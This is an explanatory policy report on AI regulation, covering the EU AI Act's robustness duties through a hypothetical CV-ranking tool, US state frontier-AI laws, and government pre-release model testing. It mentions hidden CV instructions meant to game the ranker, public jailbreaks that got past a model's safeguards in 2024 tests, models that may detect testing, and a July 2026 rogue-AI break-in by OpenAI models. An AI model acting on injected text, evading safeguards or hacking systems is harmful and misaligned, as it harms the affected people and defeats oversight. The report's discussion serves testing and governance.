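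### Declaration, CE mark and fines

After a successful assessment, the provider signs an EU declaration of conformity and so takes legal responsibility for the system's compliance. It adds the CE mark, which also appears on toys and electrical goods in Europe. For most Annex III uses, it also registers the system in an EU database. The CE mark on a hiring tool is the provider's own statement that the tool complies, since no public body will have tested it.

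A provider that breaks these rules can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, according to myctrl.tools' compliance guide *Art. 15 Accuracy, Robustness and Cybersecurity*. The limit for large companies is whichever figure is higher. Small firms face the lower figure, and the amendment extended this to "small mid-caps", the next size up. A company with a turnover of €1 billion could therefore owe up to €30 million, and a small firm with €4 million up to €120,000. Authorities can also order a company to fix a product or take it off the market.

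National authorities will supervise most providers. If one company makes both a general-purpose model and a hiring tool based on it, the Commission's AI Office will supervise the tool instead. The office can inspect premises, order access to the system and impose daily penalties on a company that refuses to cooperate.

### A tool that ranks job applicants

Suppose a software company sells a tool that reads applications for office jobs in Ireland and gives the employer a shortlist of 20. Filtering applications and evaluating candidates are on the Annex III list, and the tool profiles people, so the company cannot use the exception for low-risk systems. Its robustness claim might read:

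> Version 2.1 of the applicant ranker (text reader, scoring model and shortlist rule) will make the same shortlisting decision at least 98% of the time when an applicant sends the same CV in another common file format or with up to five typing errors. At employers that supplied no training data, it will shortlist at least 80% of the applicants whom experienced recruiters would interview. Hidden text in a CV will put an unqualified applicant on the shortlist in fewer than 1 in 100 attempts.

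The company writes down three tests and their pass marks before running them.

| Test | What the testers do | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| Changed files | Take one application from each of 1,000 past vacancies, alter only that file, and rank the vacancy again | At most 12 applicants move onto or off the shortlist |
| New employers | Ask recruiters who cannot see the ranking whom they would interview, then compare | The tool shortlists at least 80% of their choices, overall and separately among women, men and people over 50 |
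| Hidden instructions | Insert 300 different hidden messages, such as white text asking for a top ranking, into unqualified applicants' CVs | None reaches the shortlist |

The first test's limit of 12 changed decisions in 1,000 comes from the 98% claim. At 12, the 95% upper bound on the true rate is about 1.9%, and at 13 it exceeds 2%.

The choice of applicants matters even more. An applicant the tool ranks 300th will stay off the shortlist whatever the file format, so a test that includes many such people is easy to pass. If only a tenth of applicants are near the cut-off and all the changes happen among them, a 2% rate overall means a 20% rate for the people whose chances depend on the tool. An honest company would report both figures, but Articles 9 and 15 don't specifically require the 20% figure.

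The new-employer test has a similar weakness. Suppose the recruiters chose only 60 people over 50 and the tool shortlisted 48 of them. The tool would pass with exactly 80%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 68% to 88%. The Act requires a probabilistic threshold but does not specify how sure the provider must be that the system meets it.

To compare ethnic groups or disabled applicants, the company would need sensitive personal data. The Act lets the company use such data to find and correct bias if other data, including synthetic data, would not be enough. The company must restrict access to the sensitive data and delete them afterwards.

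Now suppose the first test fails because 31 decisions change, most of them for scanned CVs. The company could repair the text reader, or it could tell employers not to accept scans. Article 9 favours the repair where it is technically feasible. After the repair the company runs the test again and keeps both reports. Its evidence file would then contain:

- the tool's version, intended purpose and known limits
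- a dated record of the pass marks, from before the tests
- the origin of the test applications, and which kinds of applicant are missing
- the logs and signed reports of every run, including the failed one
- the remaining risks, and the company's reasons for accepting them
- the instructions for employers, with the accuracy figures

*Article 15*, a compliance checklist from the German research institute Fraunhofer FOKUS, has yes/no items for much of this, such as whether the provider has completed and recorded robustness tests under difficult conditions. The checklist helps find gaps in the provider's documentation, but a report on a very easy test would still count as a "yes".

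The managing director then signs the declaration of conformity. The declaration must include the signatory's name and position, but the Act does not require any particular level of seniority.

The law left nearly every important choice to the company, including what a good shortlist is, which changes to test, how many errors to tolerate and how large a sample to use. The company could have allowed 10% of decisions to change instead of 2%. A market surveillance authority could later argue that 10% was not "appropriate", but only after looking at the file, and the tool might have ranked thousands of people by then.

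### What EN 18286 covers

A harmonised standard could settle some of these choices. The first one under the Act is EN 18286:2026, on quality management. Digital Policy Alert, a database of technology rules, records that CEN and CENELEC adopted it on 12 July 2026 and that it took effect as a harmonised standard on 14 October, after the Commission cited it in the Official Journal. A provider that follows it is presumed to comply with the parts of the Act it covers, chiefly Article 17. According to the European Commission, this shifts the burden of proof, so an authority would have to show that the provider's quality management did not comply.

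CEN's *Artificial intelligence* (2026) reproduces part of the October 2025 draft. It covers management's responsibilities, staff competence, verification and validation, data, suppliers, changes to the system, monitoring after sale and reporting of serious incidents. It defines quality as compliance with the AI Act, unlike the general quality standard ISO 9001, which also covers customers' expectations.

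Under the draft, the provider chooses an approach to robustness and documents it. The provider can use harmonised standards, common specifications, other standards or its own technical solution. One example is a maker of fall detectors that relies on a method it developed internally after a detailed risk assessment.

The hiring company could therefore set its threshold at 10% and still follow EN 18286. It would have a compliance strategy, a responsible manager and a signed test report, but one applicant in ten could gain or lose a place because of a file format. Like ISO/IEC 42001, EN 18286 deals with how a company works, not with how well its product performs, so CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* exaggerates when it says "This standard changes everything".

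The standards that deal with the product itself are still drafts: prEN 18228 on risk management, prEN 18282 on cybersecurity and prEN 18229-2 on accuracy and robustness. The risk management text was still a working draft when the enquiry on EN 18286 began in October 2025. Providers cannot get the presumption of conformity for robustness until the Commission cites a finished standard on it.

### Why the EU postponed the duties

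The amendment took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before the duties for Annex III systems would have begun. It delayed those duties by 16 months and the duties for AI in regulated products by 12. In the preamble, the European Union said it did this mainly because the standards and official guidance were late and many of the national authorities that would supervise providers and designate notified bodies had not been set up on time. It argued that keeping the old date would have raised companies' costs more than could be justified.

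This argument is fair for small firms, which might have had to replace their own methods a year later. A duty also achieves little if nobody is ready to enforce it.

But the Act does not make standards a condition of compliance. The draft of EN 18286 notes that assessors can apply the essential requirements "even in the absence of harmonized standards". As the hiring example shows, a company can set a threshold and test against it without waiting for a standard. The delay makes job applicants and borrowers wait 16 months longer for protection, and companies that prepared on time have paid for work that their competitors could put off. The new dates are fixed, so if the standards are late again, the EU will face the same choice in 2027.

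The exemption for older products is a more serious weakness. A system already on the market when the duties begin is exempt until its design changes significantly. According to the preamble, selling a single unit is enough, and the provider can then keep selling the same model without new certification. A company could launch its hiring tool in November 2027, skip the conformity assessment and sell the unchanged tool for years. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if unchanged, but systems for private employers have no final deadline. Most software changes often, which should limit the problem, but the exemption gives companies a reason to delay a major redesign even when the product needs one.

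### Is the law too vague?

*Lost in Vagueness* (Tamponi, Prunkl and colleagues, 2025) argues that Article 15 sets general aims without the metrics or thresholds that a provider needs. It says that calling a system "robust" means little without specifying which part of its performance has to stay stable ("robustness of what") and which changes it has to withstand ("robustness to what"). In the hiring example, the first test checked whether the shortlisting decision stayed stable despite different file formats and typing errors. A rival could instead test whether its tool's average score stayed stable in a different year, and also call the tool robust.

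The measure of performance a system needs depends on which errors do the most harm. A filter that selects videos for children should rarely let a harmful one through, even if it blocks many harmless ones. A shop that wants to catch most shoplifters may accept more false alarms.

For the second question, the researchers compare two published studies of medical image classifiers. One study attacked a kidney cancer classifier with six kinds of deliberately altered image. The other tested a tuberculosis classifier, trained on chest X-rays from a hospital in Shenzhen, on American X-rays. Both studies used the same general type of neural network and measured performance by the area under the curve, but a hospital could learn little about one kind of robustness from a test of the other.

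The comparison shows that robustness has several meanings, but it does not rule out an effective general standard. The two research teams asked different questions, and a hospital might well want answers to both. A general standard could require every provider to consider attacks and new populations, and to justify leaving either out of its tests.

Tamponi and colleagues are more convincing on what the Commission has asked for. *Harmonised Standards for the European AI Act*, a 2024 brief from the Commission's Joint Research Centre, called for a small number of requirements that would apply to all sectors and also be "sufficiently prescriptive and clear". Tamponi's group calls this combination hardly feasible. The Commission was more realistic in its formal request to CEN and CENELEC. It allowed for specifications by sector and asked for at least a range of technical options, with guidance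 on using them.

Like Bisconti and Galisai, they propose general standards supplemented by more detailed ones for each field, which would list the changes that a system in that field should withstand. The standards bodies would also keep a repository of methods and benchmarks, and providers could add to it between official updates. This could keep advice from going out of date, but providers would have an incentive to contribute tests that their own products pass, so someone independent would have to review the entries. The plan is untested and would require more documents from committees that are already late.

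There is a good case for keeping the Act general. The European Commission explained to the Ombudsman that, since 1985, EU product laws have stated "essential" requirements and left the technical detail to standards. Article 15 has to cover products as different as hiring tools, face recognition systems and medical scanners. Parliament and the member states needed a new regulation to change even the Act's dates, and a table of thresholds would need changing far more often.

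The vagueness of Article 15 is defensible only if more specific documents spell out what it requires, and for robustness these do not exist yet. For hiring tools, a short sector standard could require tests with changed files, new employers and hidden instructions, and make providers report results for applicants near the cut-off. The committee could leave most pass marks open at first and still make it much harder for providers to pass with an easy test.

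## What does the law require of frontier developers before release?

The EU and three US states have passed laws aimed at the most capable general-purpose models. All four require large developers to assess the risk of very serious harm and to have written documentation about it by the time of release. None requires developers to get permission first, so a company can release a frontier model without anyone outside the company agreeing that it is safe.

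### The four laws compared

*Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026), by the law firm Latham & Watkins, compares the three state laws: California's SB 53, New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act and Illinois's SB 315. These laws share most of their wording, while the EU's rules differ more.

| | EU AI Act | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|---|
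| In force | Duties since August 2025, enforcement since August 2026 | January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027, but framework and audit from 2028 |
| Who is covered | Providers of models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, or that the Commission designates | Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations; most duties apply only above $500 million in yearly revenue | As in California | As in California |
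| What they must test | Risks of large-scale harm, including by adversarial testing | Whatever their own framework says | As in California | As in California |
| What they must produce for release | A model report for the EU's AI Office, if they follow the Code of Practice | A public transparency report | As in California | As in California |
| Who checks | The AI Office, and outside evaluators under the Code | The attorney general, who can sue | A new state office and the attorney general | A yearly independent auditor and the attorney general |
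| Largest fine | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | As in New York |

The revenue limit leaves a gap. A start-up with $400 million in revenue could use investors' money to train the most dangerous model of the year, and California law would require it to publish only basic facts at release, such as the model's languages and intended uses. The start-up would still have to report serious incidents and avoid misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but it would not need a safety framework or a summary of any risk tests.

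The EU can fine a developer with $20 billion in revenue up to $600 million, while California's upper limit is $1 million, or 0.005% of that revenue. Bad publicity or a lost government contract would probably worry such a company more than California's fine.

### What the EU requires

Article 55 of the AI Act covers general-purpose models with "systemic risk", meaning a risk of large-scale harm. Providers must evaluate these models with state-of-the-art methods, but the article gives little more detail about testing. They must also reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft.

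The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which 13 independent experts drew up and the Commission published in July 2025, sets out the details. The Code is voluntary, but regulators will assume that a provider following it meets the matching duties in the Act. Providers that don't follow it have to prove compliance in their own way. Anthropic and OpenAI signed the whole Code, while xAI signed only its Safety and Security chapter. As of January 2026, Meta had declined to sign.

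Under that chapter, a signatory must examine at least four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control of the model; hacking; and harmful manipulation of people. For each risk, the signatory works out how the harm could happen, tests the model, and estimates how likely and how severe the harm would be. Benchmarks, red-teaming and uplift studies count as suitable methods. The tests must be rigorous enough for others to reproduce, and testers must try to draw out the abilities that a realistic attacker could use.

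The signatory then compares the results with its acceptance criteria, which must be measurable, based on the model's capabilities, and set before the results are known. If any risk is above the acceptable level, the signatory must add safeguards and assess the model again before releasing it. The signatory still decides how much risk is acceptable, as it does under NIST's framework.

Independent outside evaluators must also test the model unless the provider cannot find a qualified evaluator or the model is "similarly safe" to another model already shown to comply. Similarity is judged by benchmark scores and by features such as the model's architecture. Usually only a company that provides both models has enough information to compare them, so this second exception mainly helps companies that update their own models. It needs careful oversight because two very different models can get similar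 scores on a saturated benchmark.

The provider records all this in a model report, which explains why the remaining risks are acceptable and includes any reports from outside evaluators. The provider sends it to the Commission's AI Office. A signatory has to publish only a summary, and only if the model may be riskier than comparable models already sold in the EU and publication is needed to assess or reduce the risks. The Code also has rules on who inside the company is responsible for risk.

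For the first year, the AI Office could not enforce any of these duties. Its enforcement powers began on 2 August 2026, according to EUbusiness' *EU starts to enforce AI Act rules and transparency requirements* (2026). The Commission can now demand documents, evaluate a model itself or through experts it appoints, and require a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. It can fine a provider that refuses. The AI Office has also opened a confidential channel for whistleblowers and another for companies that build products on someone else's model and suspect its provider of breaking the rules. These channels could matter a good deal because a faulty evaluation is hard to spot in a report written by the company that ran it.

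### What the states require

SB 53, which AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces in full, requires a large developer to write, publish and follow a "frontier AI framework". The framework must describe the developer's approach to ten subjects, including its thresholds for dangerous capabilities, its safeguards, its use of outside assessors, and how it reviews test results when deciding whether to release a model or use it extensively inside the company. The law does not specify a test for any of the ten subjects or a result that would prevent a release.

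The company must also publish a transparency report when it releases a new or substantially modified model. The report summarises the company's assessments of catastrophic risk, their results, and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. A system card that contains this information is enough. The law defines catastrophic risk as the risk that a model will contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage. The model must contribute by giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, by committing a cyberattack or serious crime without human oversight, or by escaping the control of its developer or user.

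The major developers already published frameworks voluntarily, as the legislature noted in the law's text, so the law mostly made an existing practice compulsory. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) described it as "very light-touch". The attorney general can now sue a large developer for breaking its own framework or misleading people about it, although a statement made reasonably and in good faith is not a violation.

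New York copied most of this but made a few changes that could matter. California requires a developer's framework to describe how the developer "approaches" each subject, while New York State Senate's *Transparency requirements* (2026) requires it to describe "in detail" how the developer "handles" each one. The New York wording therefore gives a court more basis for ruling against a company that publishes only generalities.

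Both states also require summaries, every three months by default, of the risks from models that a developer uses internally. This is sensible given how many of the 2026 incidents involved unreleased models. In California the developer can specify another reasonable schedule, but under New York's bill text (New York State Senate, 2026), the state office has to agree to it.

That office is part of New York's financial regulator and can write further rules, including extra reporting requirements, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). California's attorney general nearly got a narrower power over the law's key definitions, but the final bill instead has the state's technology department recommend changes to the legislature, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates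 AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026) reports that New York's attorney general announced a dedicated enforcement unit on 17 November and that registration for large developers is open. A developer that fails to file its registration details can owe $1,000 a day, according to Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1428* (2026).

Illinois added a requirement that, from 2028, large developers hire an independent auditor every year to judge whether they have substantially complied with the law. Neither the developer nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other, and the developer may not make payment depend on the result. The auditor can read unredacted versions of everything the developer published, though the developer may insist that the auditor work on its premises and take no notes away. Within 30 days of receiving the audit report, the developer must publish a summary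 and a redacted copy.

Illinois's audit requirement is the biggest advance in any of the three state laws. The law firm Cooley, in *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026), calls it a shift towards independent verification. But auditors may be hard to find. Latham & Watkins expect that financial auditors will often lack AI knowledge and AI safety researchers will lack audit experience. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, add that the audit must follow generally accepted auditing standards, which accountants developed for quite different work.

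The audit is also yearly and does not have to come before a release. Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 and had released Fable 5.2 by November. At that pace, an auditor would often examine decisions about models that customers had already stopped using.

Most developers will have to comply with all three states' laws because they sell nationwide. In *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine calls the result a de facto national standard.

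### A company's own promises and an outside standard

SB 53 requires developers to follow their own frameworks rather than an outside standard, so their duties can differ widely. Suppose the law covers two companies. One promises in its framework to run an uplift study with at least 240 participants before releasing any model that does well on biology benchmarks. The other promises to "carry out such evaluations as we consider appropriate".

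Both companies then release similar models without an uplift study. The first has broken its framework, and the attorney general could seek a penalty of up to $1 million, while the second has probably broken nothing. An Illinois auditor would have to list the first company's lapse as a deviation and might list none for the second, even though the first company was more careful about biology when it wrote its rules.

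This gives companies a reason to promise less. Public criticism of vague frameworks discourages them from doing so, and New York's requirement for detail may too. A company can also change its framework. It must publish any material change, with a justification, within 30 days, but the law does not clearly stop it from releasing a model under a weakened framework before publishing the change.

An outside standard would set some of the requirements. It could, for instance, bar a model from general release unless the upper end of the 95% interval for its uplift is below ten percentage points. No frontier law has a rule like that, and any number chosen today would be hard to defend because the methods for measuring uplift are so unsettled.

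The EU falls somewhere in between, prescribing four risks to examine, a level of rigour and, for signatories, outside evaluators, but leaving the acceptable level of risk to the provider. The states could move in the same direction without new laws, because a developer's framework must already describe how it incorporates national and international standards. Once NIST's draft guide to uplift studies is final, a company that ignores it can at least expect to be asked why.

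### What the first year of SB 53 has shown

At least some Californian developers have published what the law asks for. Anthropic announced its framework in *Sharing our compliance framework for California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act* (2025), two weeks before the law took effect. It had endorsed the law, SB 53, partly because it lets companies choose how to carry out their safety measures. Anthropic has also published long system cards, but the one for Mythos 5.2 left its biology threshold unclear, as Mowshowitz complained.

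The most thorough study of the law so far is *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), published by the Carnegie Endowment, a foreign-policy think tank. It describes a bargain in which the state trusts companies to design their own risk management and disclose the evidence, while government bodies check the companies' claims. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues think this was the right first step, because nobody yet knows enough to write detailed rules and the disclosures should help lawmakers learn. They also list basic questions California still has to settle, including which companies the law should cover, how detailed a framework should be, and how officials should sort the information they receive about incidents.

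One contributor to the study has since joined California's Office of Emergency Services, which receives the incident reports, and another has joined Anthropic. The study discloses both moves, and readers should know about them, though they don't make the analysis wrong.

California's "trust but verify" approach is much more developed on trust than on verification. SB 53 requires the Office of Emergency Services to review incident reports, but does not give it power to inspect a laboratory or run its own tests. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) argues that the state has no systematic way to check compliance and will depend on journalists, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. The group campaigns for stronger rules, but the text of the law supports this criticism. Singer and colleagues also conclude that California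 needs to strengthen its system for evaluating models.

A Stanford Law School review, *California's "Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act" Gap Analysis* (2026), rates SB 53 "vague" on safety, accountability and governance. It notes that the law does not require red-teaming or an independent audit, or prohibit deploying a dangerous model. The review judges the law partly against measures the legislature had deliberately rejected, so a low rating was to be expected, but it still fairly lists what Californians cannot assume about a newly released model.

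The first big test of California's SB 53 was the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's models. According to Pho (2026), in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*, state officials said the break-in did not meet the threshold for a report. Apart from one category for models that deceive their own developers, a "critical safety incident" has to involve death, bodily injury or harm from a catastrophic risk, so a break-in that hurts nobody falls outside most of the definition. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, blames Governor Gavin Newsom, who vetoed his broader bill, SB 1047, in 2024.

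This is a serious flaw in a law meant mainly to produce early evidence. If officials hear about a new kind of failure only after someone is injured, it is too late to do much about it. The public learned of the July break-in anyway, but next time a company could keep quiet without breaking this part of the law. California is not unusual. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (Qiao, Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2026) assessed 24 countries for the World Internet Conference, a China-based body, and found that fewer than 30% had fairly stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses.

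Outsiders will find it hard to judge how well reporting works, even when it happens, because the reports are exempt from California's public records law and the state's first anonymised summary is not due until January 2027.

### Bills that would go further

By 4 December 2026, members of Congress had put forward three major federal proposals, none of which is law. Transformer, a news outlet covering AI policy, compares them in *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026). Each would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department that could evaluate frontier models and block dangerous ones, and each would leave stronger state laws in place.

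- **The FRONTIER Act**, from Representative Lori Trahan, provides for evaluations but sets no binding federal safety standard for a model to meet.
- **The MONITOR Act**, from Senator Adam Schiff, would make developers obtain approval before releasing an advanced model.
- **The SAFE AI Act**, still a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside AI companies, where they could see tests long before launch. Most of its measures would not start for 18 months.

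Only the MONITOR Act would normally require approval before release. The other two would allow a release unless the regulator stepped in, so the regulator would have to notice any problem in time.

California may act sooner. On 7 December, lawmakers there introduced AB 1, which would place independent safety auditors inside the leading companies (PYMNTS, *California Bill Would Put Safety Auditors Inside AI Labs*, 2026). In *RTFB*, Mowshowitz (2026) supports the bill and expects something like it to pass. He also backs SB 27, a much more aggressive bill that would limit the computing power companies use for AI research and make them wait before using a new model for that research. He says he would not have endorsed such a bill a year ago because he would have worried that officials would apply it badly.

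### Disclosure or prior approval?

Supporters of disclosure argue first that AI changes too quickly for prescriptive rules to keep up. An agency that fixed its tests in 2024 would have been testing for the wrong things by 2026. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, argues for this reason that compulsory transparency is the right place to start. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* similarly presents SB 53 as a way to collect the evidence that later rules will need.

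Approval also takes time. If a developer released six models a year, one after another, and each waited 30 days for a decision, the developer would have a model awaiting approval for about half the year. Some of these models would have helped people during the wait, for instance by finding flaws in hospital software before criminals did. GovAI's page for *Trust but Verify* (2026) lists a June 2026 study of models that developers released late, or not at all, in the EU and the UK. Regulation is a likely cause, though companies can also have commercial reasons for launching late.

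Expertise is another problem because, as Singer and colleagues note, the companies hold much of the relevant technical knowledge. A regulator would be relying on the same difficult evidence as the developer, with small samples, unclear thresholds and models that may detect that they are being tested. It might approve a dangerous model and give the public false confidence, or refuse a harmless one because officials fear being blamed for an accident.

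The main argument for requiring approval before release is that some harm cannot be undone. SB 53 sets the threshold for a catastrophe at 50 people killed or seriously injured or $1 billion in damage, but its largest fine for a violation is $1 million. A fine that size will not deter a company competing for a market worth far more, and it will not help the victims. A developer that has published a model's weights cannot recall the copies. Qiao and colleagues recommend testing for dangerous capabilities before deployment, with thresholds set in advance, where the consequences could be widespread and hard to reverse.

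Society already accepts this reasoning for other dangerous technologies. Another Stanford Law School article, *California's Disclosure Gambit* (2026), contrasts SB 53 with nuclear regulation, which relies on inspection and verification. The comparison is limited because engineers know fairly well what makes a reactor fail, while AI evaluators still disagree about how to measure the danger. But that uncertainty does not clearly favour disclosure, because someone still has to decide whether to release the model, and a disclosure law leaves that decision to the company that profits from the release.

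A long approval process could protect the current leaders, because large companies can afford it more easily than small ones. Lawmakers can spare small firms by setting a revenue limit, such as the $500 million one in the state laws. On the other hand, a company that voluntarily delays a launch may lose customers to a less careful rival. Requiring every company to wait reduces that risk, but only among companies the law can reach, and a developer abroad could use the delay to catch up.

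Requiring regulatory approval for every model would be hard to justify on the present evidence. It makes more sense for the few releases where a mistake would be catastrophic and permanent, such as publishing the weights of a model that comes close to its developer's own biological weapons threshold. An agency could handle a few such cases a year. The difficulty is deciding which models need approval. If that depends on the developer's own test scores, a developer that wants to avoid the process has one more reason to test less thoroughly, so outside evaluators would have to run at least the tests that decide whether a model needs approval.

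## Which models do governments test themselves before release?

The US and British governments test some models from the largest developers before release, but only if the developer agrees. China's government tests nearly every chatbot that a company wants to offer to the Chinese public, and can block its release. Its tests mostly cover what a chatbot says, while the American and British tests mostly cover what a model could help someone do.

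### The joint tests of 2024

In autumn 2024, the US and UK AI Safety Institutes tested a new version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its release on 22 October, in their first joint test of an unreleased model. According to their *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic's Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet*, the tests covered biology, hacking, software and AI development, and safeguards. Each institute ran its own tests and compared the model with three that were already available. They shared their findings with Anthropic before the release and published a summary four weeks after it.

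The US institute gave the model 40 public hacking challenges. The model solved 13, and the best comparison model solved 14. In their report on the test, US AISI and UK AISI (2024) calculate a score's standard error by dividing the standard deviation of the task scores by the square root of the number of tasks. For 13 out of 40, the standard error is about seven percentage points, so a difference of one task is too small to show which model is better.

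Publicly known jailbreaks got past the model's safeguards in most of the US tests, and the British testers could also routinely get around them. Anthropic released the model anyway, which was defensible at the time because its abilities were modest and jailbreaks also worked on other companies' models.

The institutes said only that they had access for "a limited period". They expected real users to find better ways to use the model, and to get around its safeguards, than they had. They also spent much less on each task than a human would have cost, so the scores may understate what the model could do. The results carry a disclaimer that they should not be treated as a sign that the model was safe to release.

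The two institutes then tested OpenAI's o1, released in December 2024, and got conflicting results. o1 solved 18 of the US institute's 40 hacking challenges, and the best comparison model solved 14. On AISI's challenges at the level of a "cybersecurity apprentice", o1 solved 36% and the best comparison model 46%. Either result alone would have given officials the wrong idea of how o1 compared with its rivals. The version they tested also had trouble using tools and formatting its answers. The testers built workarounds, but US AISI and UK AISI's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model* warns that a version better suited to tools might have scored higher.

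### Agreements with five companies

By May 2026 the US institute was called CAISI (now officially CAISSI) and had agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic. That month it added Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* reports that CAISI had by then completed more than 40 evaluations, including some on unreleased models. Developers often give CAISI versions of their models with reduced safeguards or none. Experts from other agencies can take part, and the agreements allow testing in classified facilities.

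This access is much better than what a university or a customer gets, but it is voluntary, and the public learns little from it. The Congressional Research Service, which advises US lawmakers, notes in *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that the earlier agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic did not provide for public transparency about the tests. They also did not cover every frontier developer. The May announcement added more developers, but not Meta.

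### Executive Order 14409

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026. It deals with models that are good at hacking, and it gave the agencies 60 days to set up a testing scheme. The official text, Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), sets out the scheme as follows:

1. Several agencies, including the National Security Agency (NSA), build a classified benchmark of hacking ability.
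2. The NSA's director, after consulting other officials, determines the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model".
3. A developer can ask the government whether a model it is still developing meets that definition.
4. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other "trusted partners".
5. The developer and the government choose those partners together, so that organisations such as operators of critical infrastructure can strengthen their defences early.

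The order states that none of this authorizes mandatory licensing or clearance, so a developer can release its model without taking any of these steps.

The period of up to 30 days ends when the developer releases the model to trusted partners, which may be well before the public launch. The order's wording sets only a maximum, so a developer could give a model to the government on Friday and to its partners on Monday.

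Even a full month does not leave time for every test. UK AISI's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, from October 2024, describes three tiers of testing. Quick automated tests take one to two weeks, including the report. If the results are worrying, more thorough tests with some manual work take another one to two weeks. The deepest tests, which include full expert red-teaming and sometimes uplift studies, can take several weeks more. A government that worked through the tiers in order would spend two to four weeks of its month before starting the deepest tests. It could start all three tiers at once, but that requires a lot of staff.

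The order's benchmark covers only hacking. A model that could help a novice make a biological weapon but was mediocre at hacking would not count as a covered frontier model. CAISI can still test such a model under its own agreements, as it tested biology in 2024.

The Congressional Research Service lists other gaps. A major developer might decline to take part, the criteria might be too narrow, or the review might be too short to find a problem. Storing sensitive details of many models in government systems also gives spies and criminals an attractive target. The order provided no new funding.

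According to the same briefing, the administration separately required Anthropic to suspend access to a frontier model with advanced hacking abilities. So if a developer treats the tests as optional, the government may still block its model without the developer's consent and without following the agreed procedure or time limit. This gives companies a practical reason to cooperate, but it makes regulation unpredictable.

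### A framework nobody outside can read

The agencies finished the framework by the 1 August deadline. Constantin (2026), in *The White House says its AI framework is done*, reported that the benchmarks and thresholds were classified. The framework itself was not classified, but the White House would not release it or say when companies would start using it. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had reviewed a draft. CBS News (2026) reported on 10 September that the White House still had not published the framework, and no report of its publication had appeared by early December.

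There are good reasons to hide the benchmark's questions and perhaps the exact threshold. If developers could see the questions, they could train a model to fail them and so avoid the designation, or the questions could end up in the training data. A realistic hacking test might also reveal flaws in systems that the government relies on. These reasons don't explain why the public can't read an unclassified document about who tests what, and for how long. The companies subject to the tests could comment on the draft, but hospitals and banks that a bad decision might harm could not.

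In *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), the Federation of American Scientists, a policy research group, objects that the NSA's director both sets the standard and decides whether a model meets it. If the benchmark has a fault, nobody outside the process can catch it. The group also complains that the order gives no criteria for choosing trusted partners, although early access to a strong model is very valuable.

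It proposes that government-funded research centres, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, assess the evaluations. These centres have secure buildings and suitable staff, and they do not depend on AI companies for funding. NIST would publish the criteria for trusted partners, and government agencies would keep the final decision. The plan is modest and practical, but the centres work under contracts with the Department of Defense, which includes the NSA. They would be independent of the developers but less clearly independent of the NSA, whose work they would be checking. Their review would also take up some of the 30 days.

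The order provides little accountability in Bovens's sense. A developer may explain itself to the government, but the order sets no consequence for a bad result. The NSA's director has no obvious forum to answer to, apart from superiors and congressional committees that can see classified material.

### CAISI's money, reports and bosses

A strong public testing centre could make up for some of this. CAISI's budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of AISI's, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story from 8 November. In April the Commerce Department hired a director and fired him within days. His successor resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST has been filling in. OpenAI has asked policymakers to give CAISI more money and support.

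CAISI has also stopped publishing its reports on how particular models perform. Members of Congress began asking why in August. The centre did publish a draft guide to uplift studies in November, but buyers cannot use it to find out how a particular model performed.

It is also unclear whom the staff work for. In October Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), citing the news site The Information, described a plan to move three senior CAISI officials to the White House. They would report to the president's science adviser and the national cyber director, whom the commerce secretary had invited six months earlier to help manage the centre. Two former officials later told the Associated Press anonymously that staff had been reporting informally to a White House office. The White House did not answer specific questions.

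A White House official told The Information that coordination with the Commerce Department had been poor and that the centre's leaders needed to be closer to where the government decides AI policy. This argument has some merit, and some supporters of the move make it too. A test that finds a dangerous model is useless if nobody in power listens to the department that holds the result, and people close to the president may find it easier to get funding.

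Critics fear that officials will soften or bury findings to please the technology industry. Nobody has produced an example, but the fear would carry much less weight if CAISI were publishing its results, because outsiders could notice a change in tone or a missing model. Moving the staff and halting the reports at about the same time removes the White House's easiest way to show that its critics are wrong. CAISI could at least publish which models it has tested, how many days it had, which subjects it covered and whether the developer changed anything as a result, since none of this would help a hacker.

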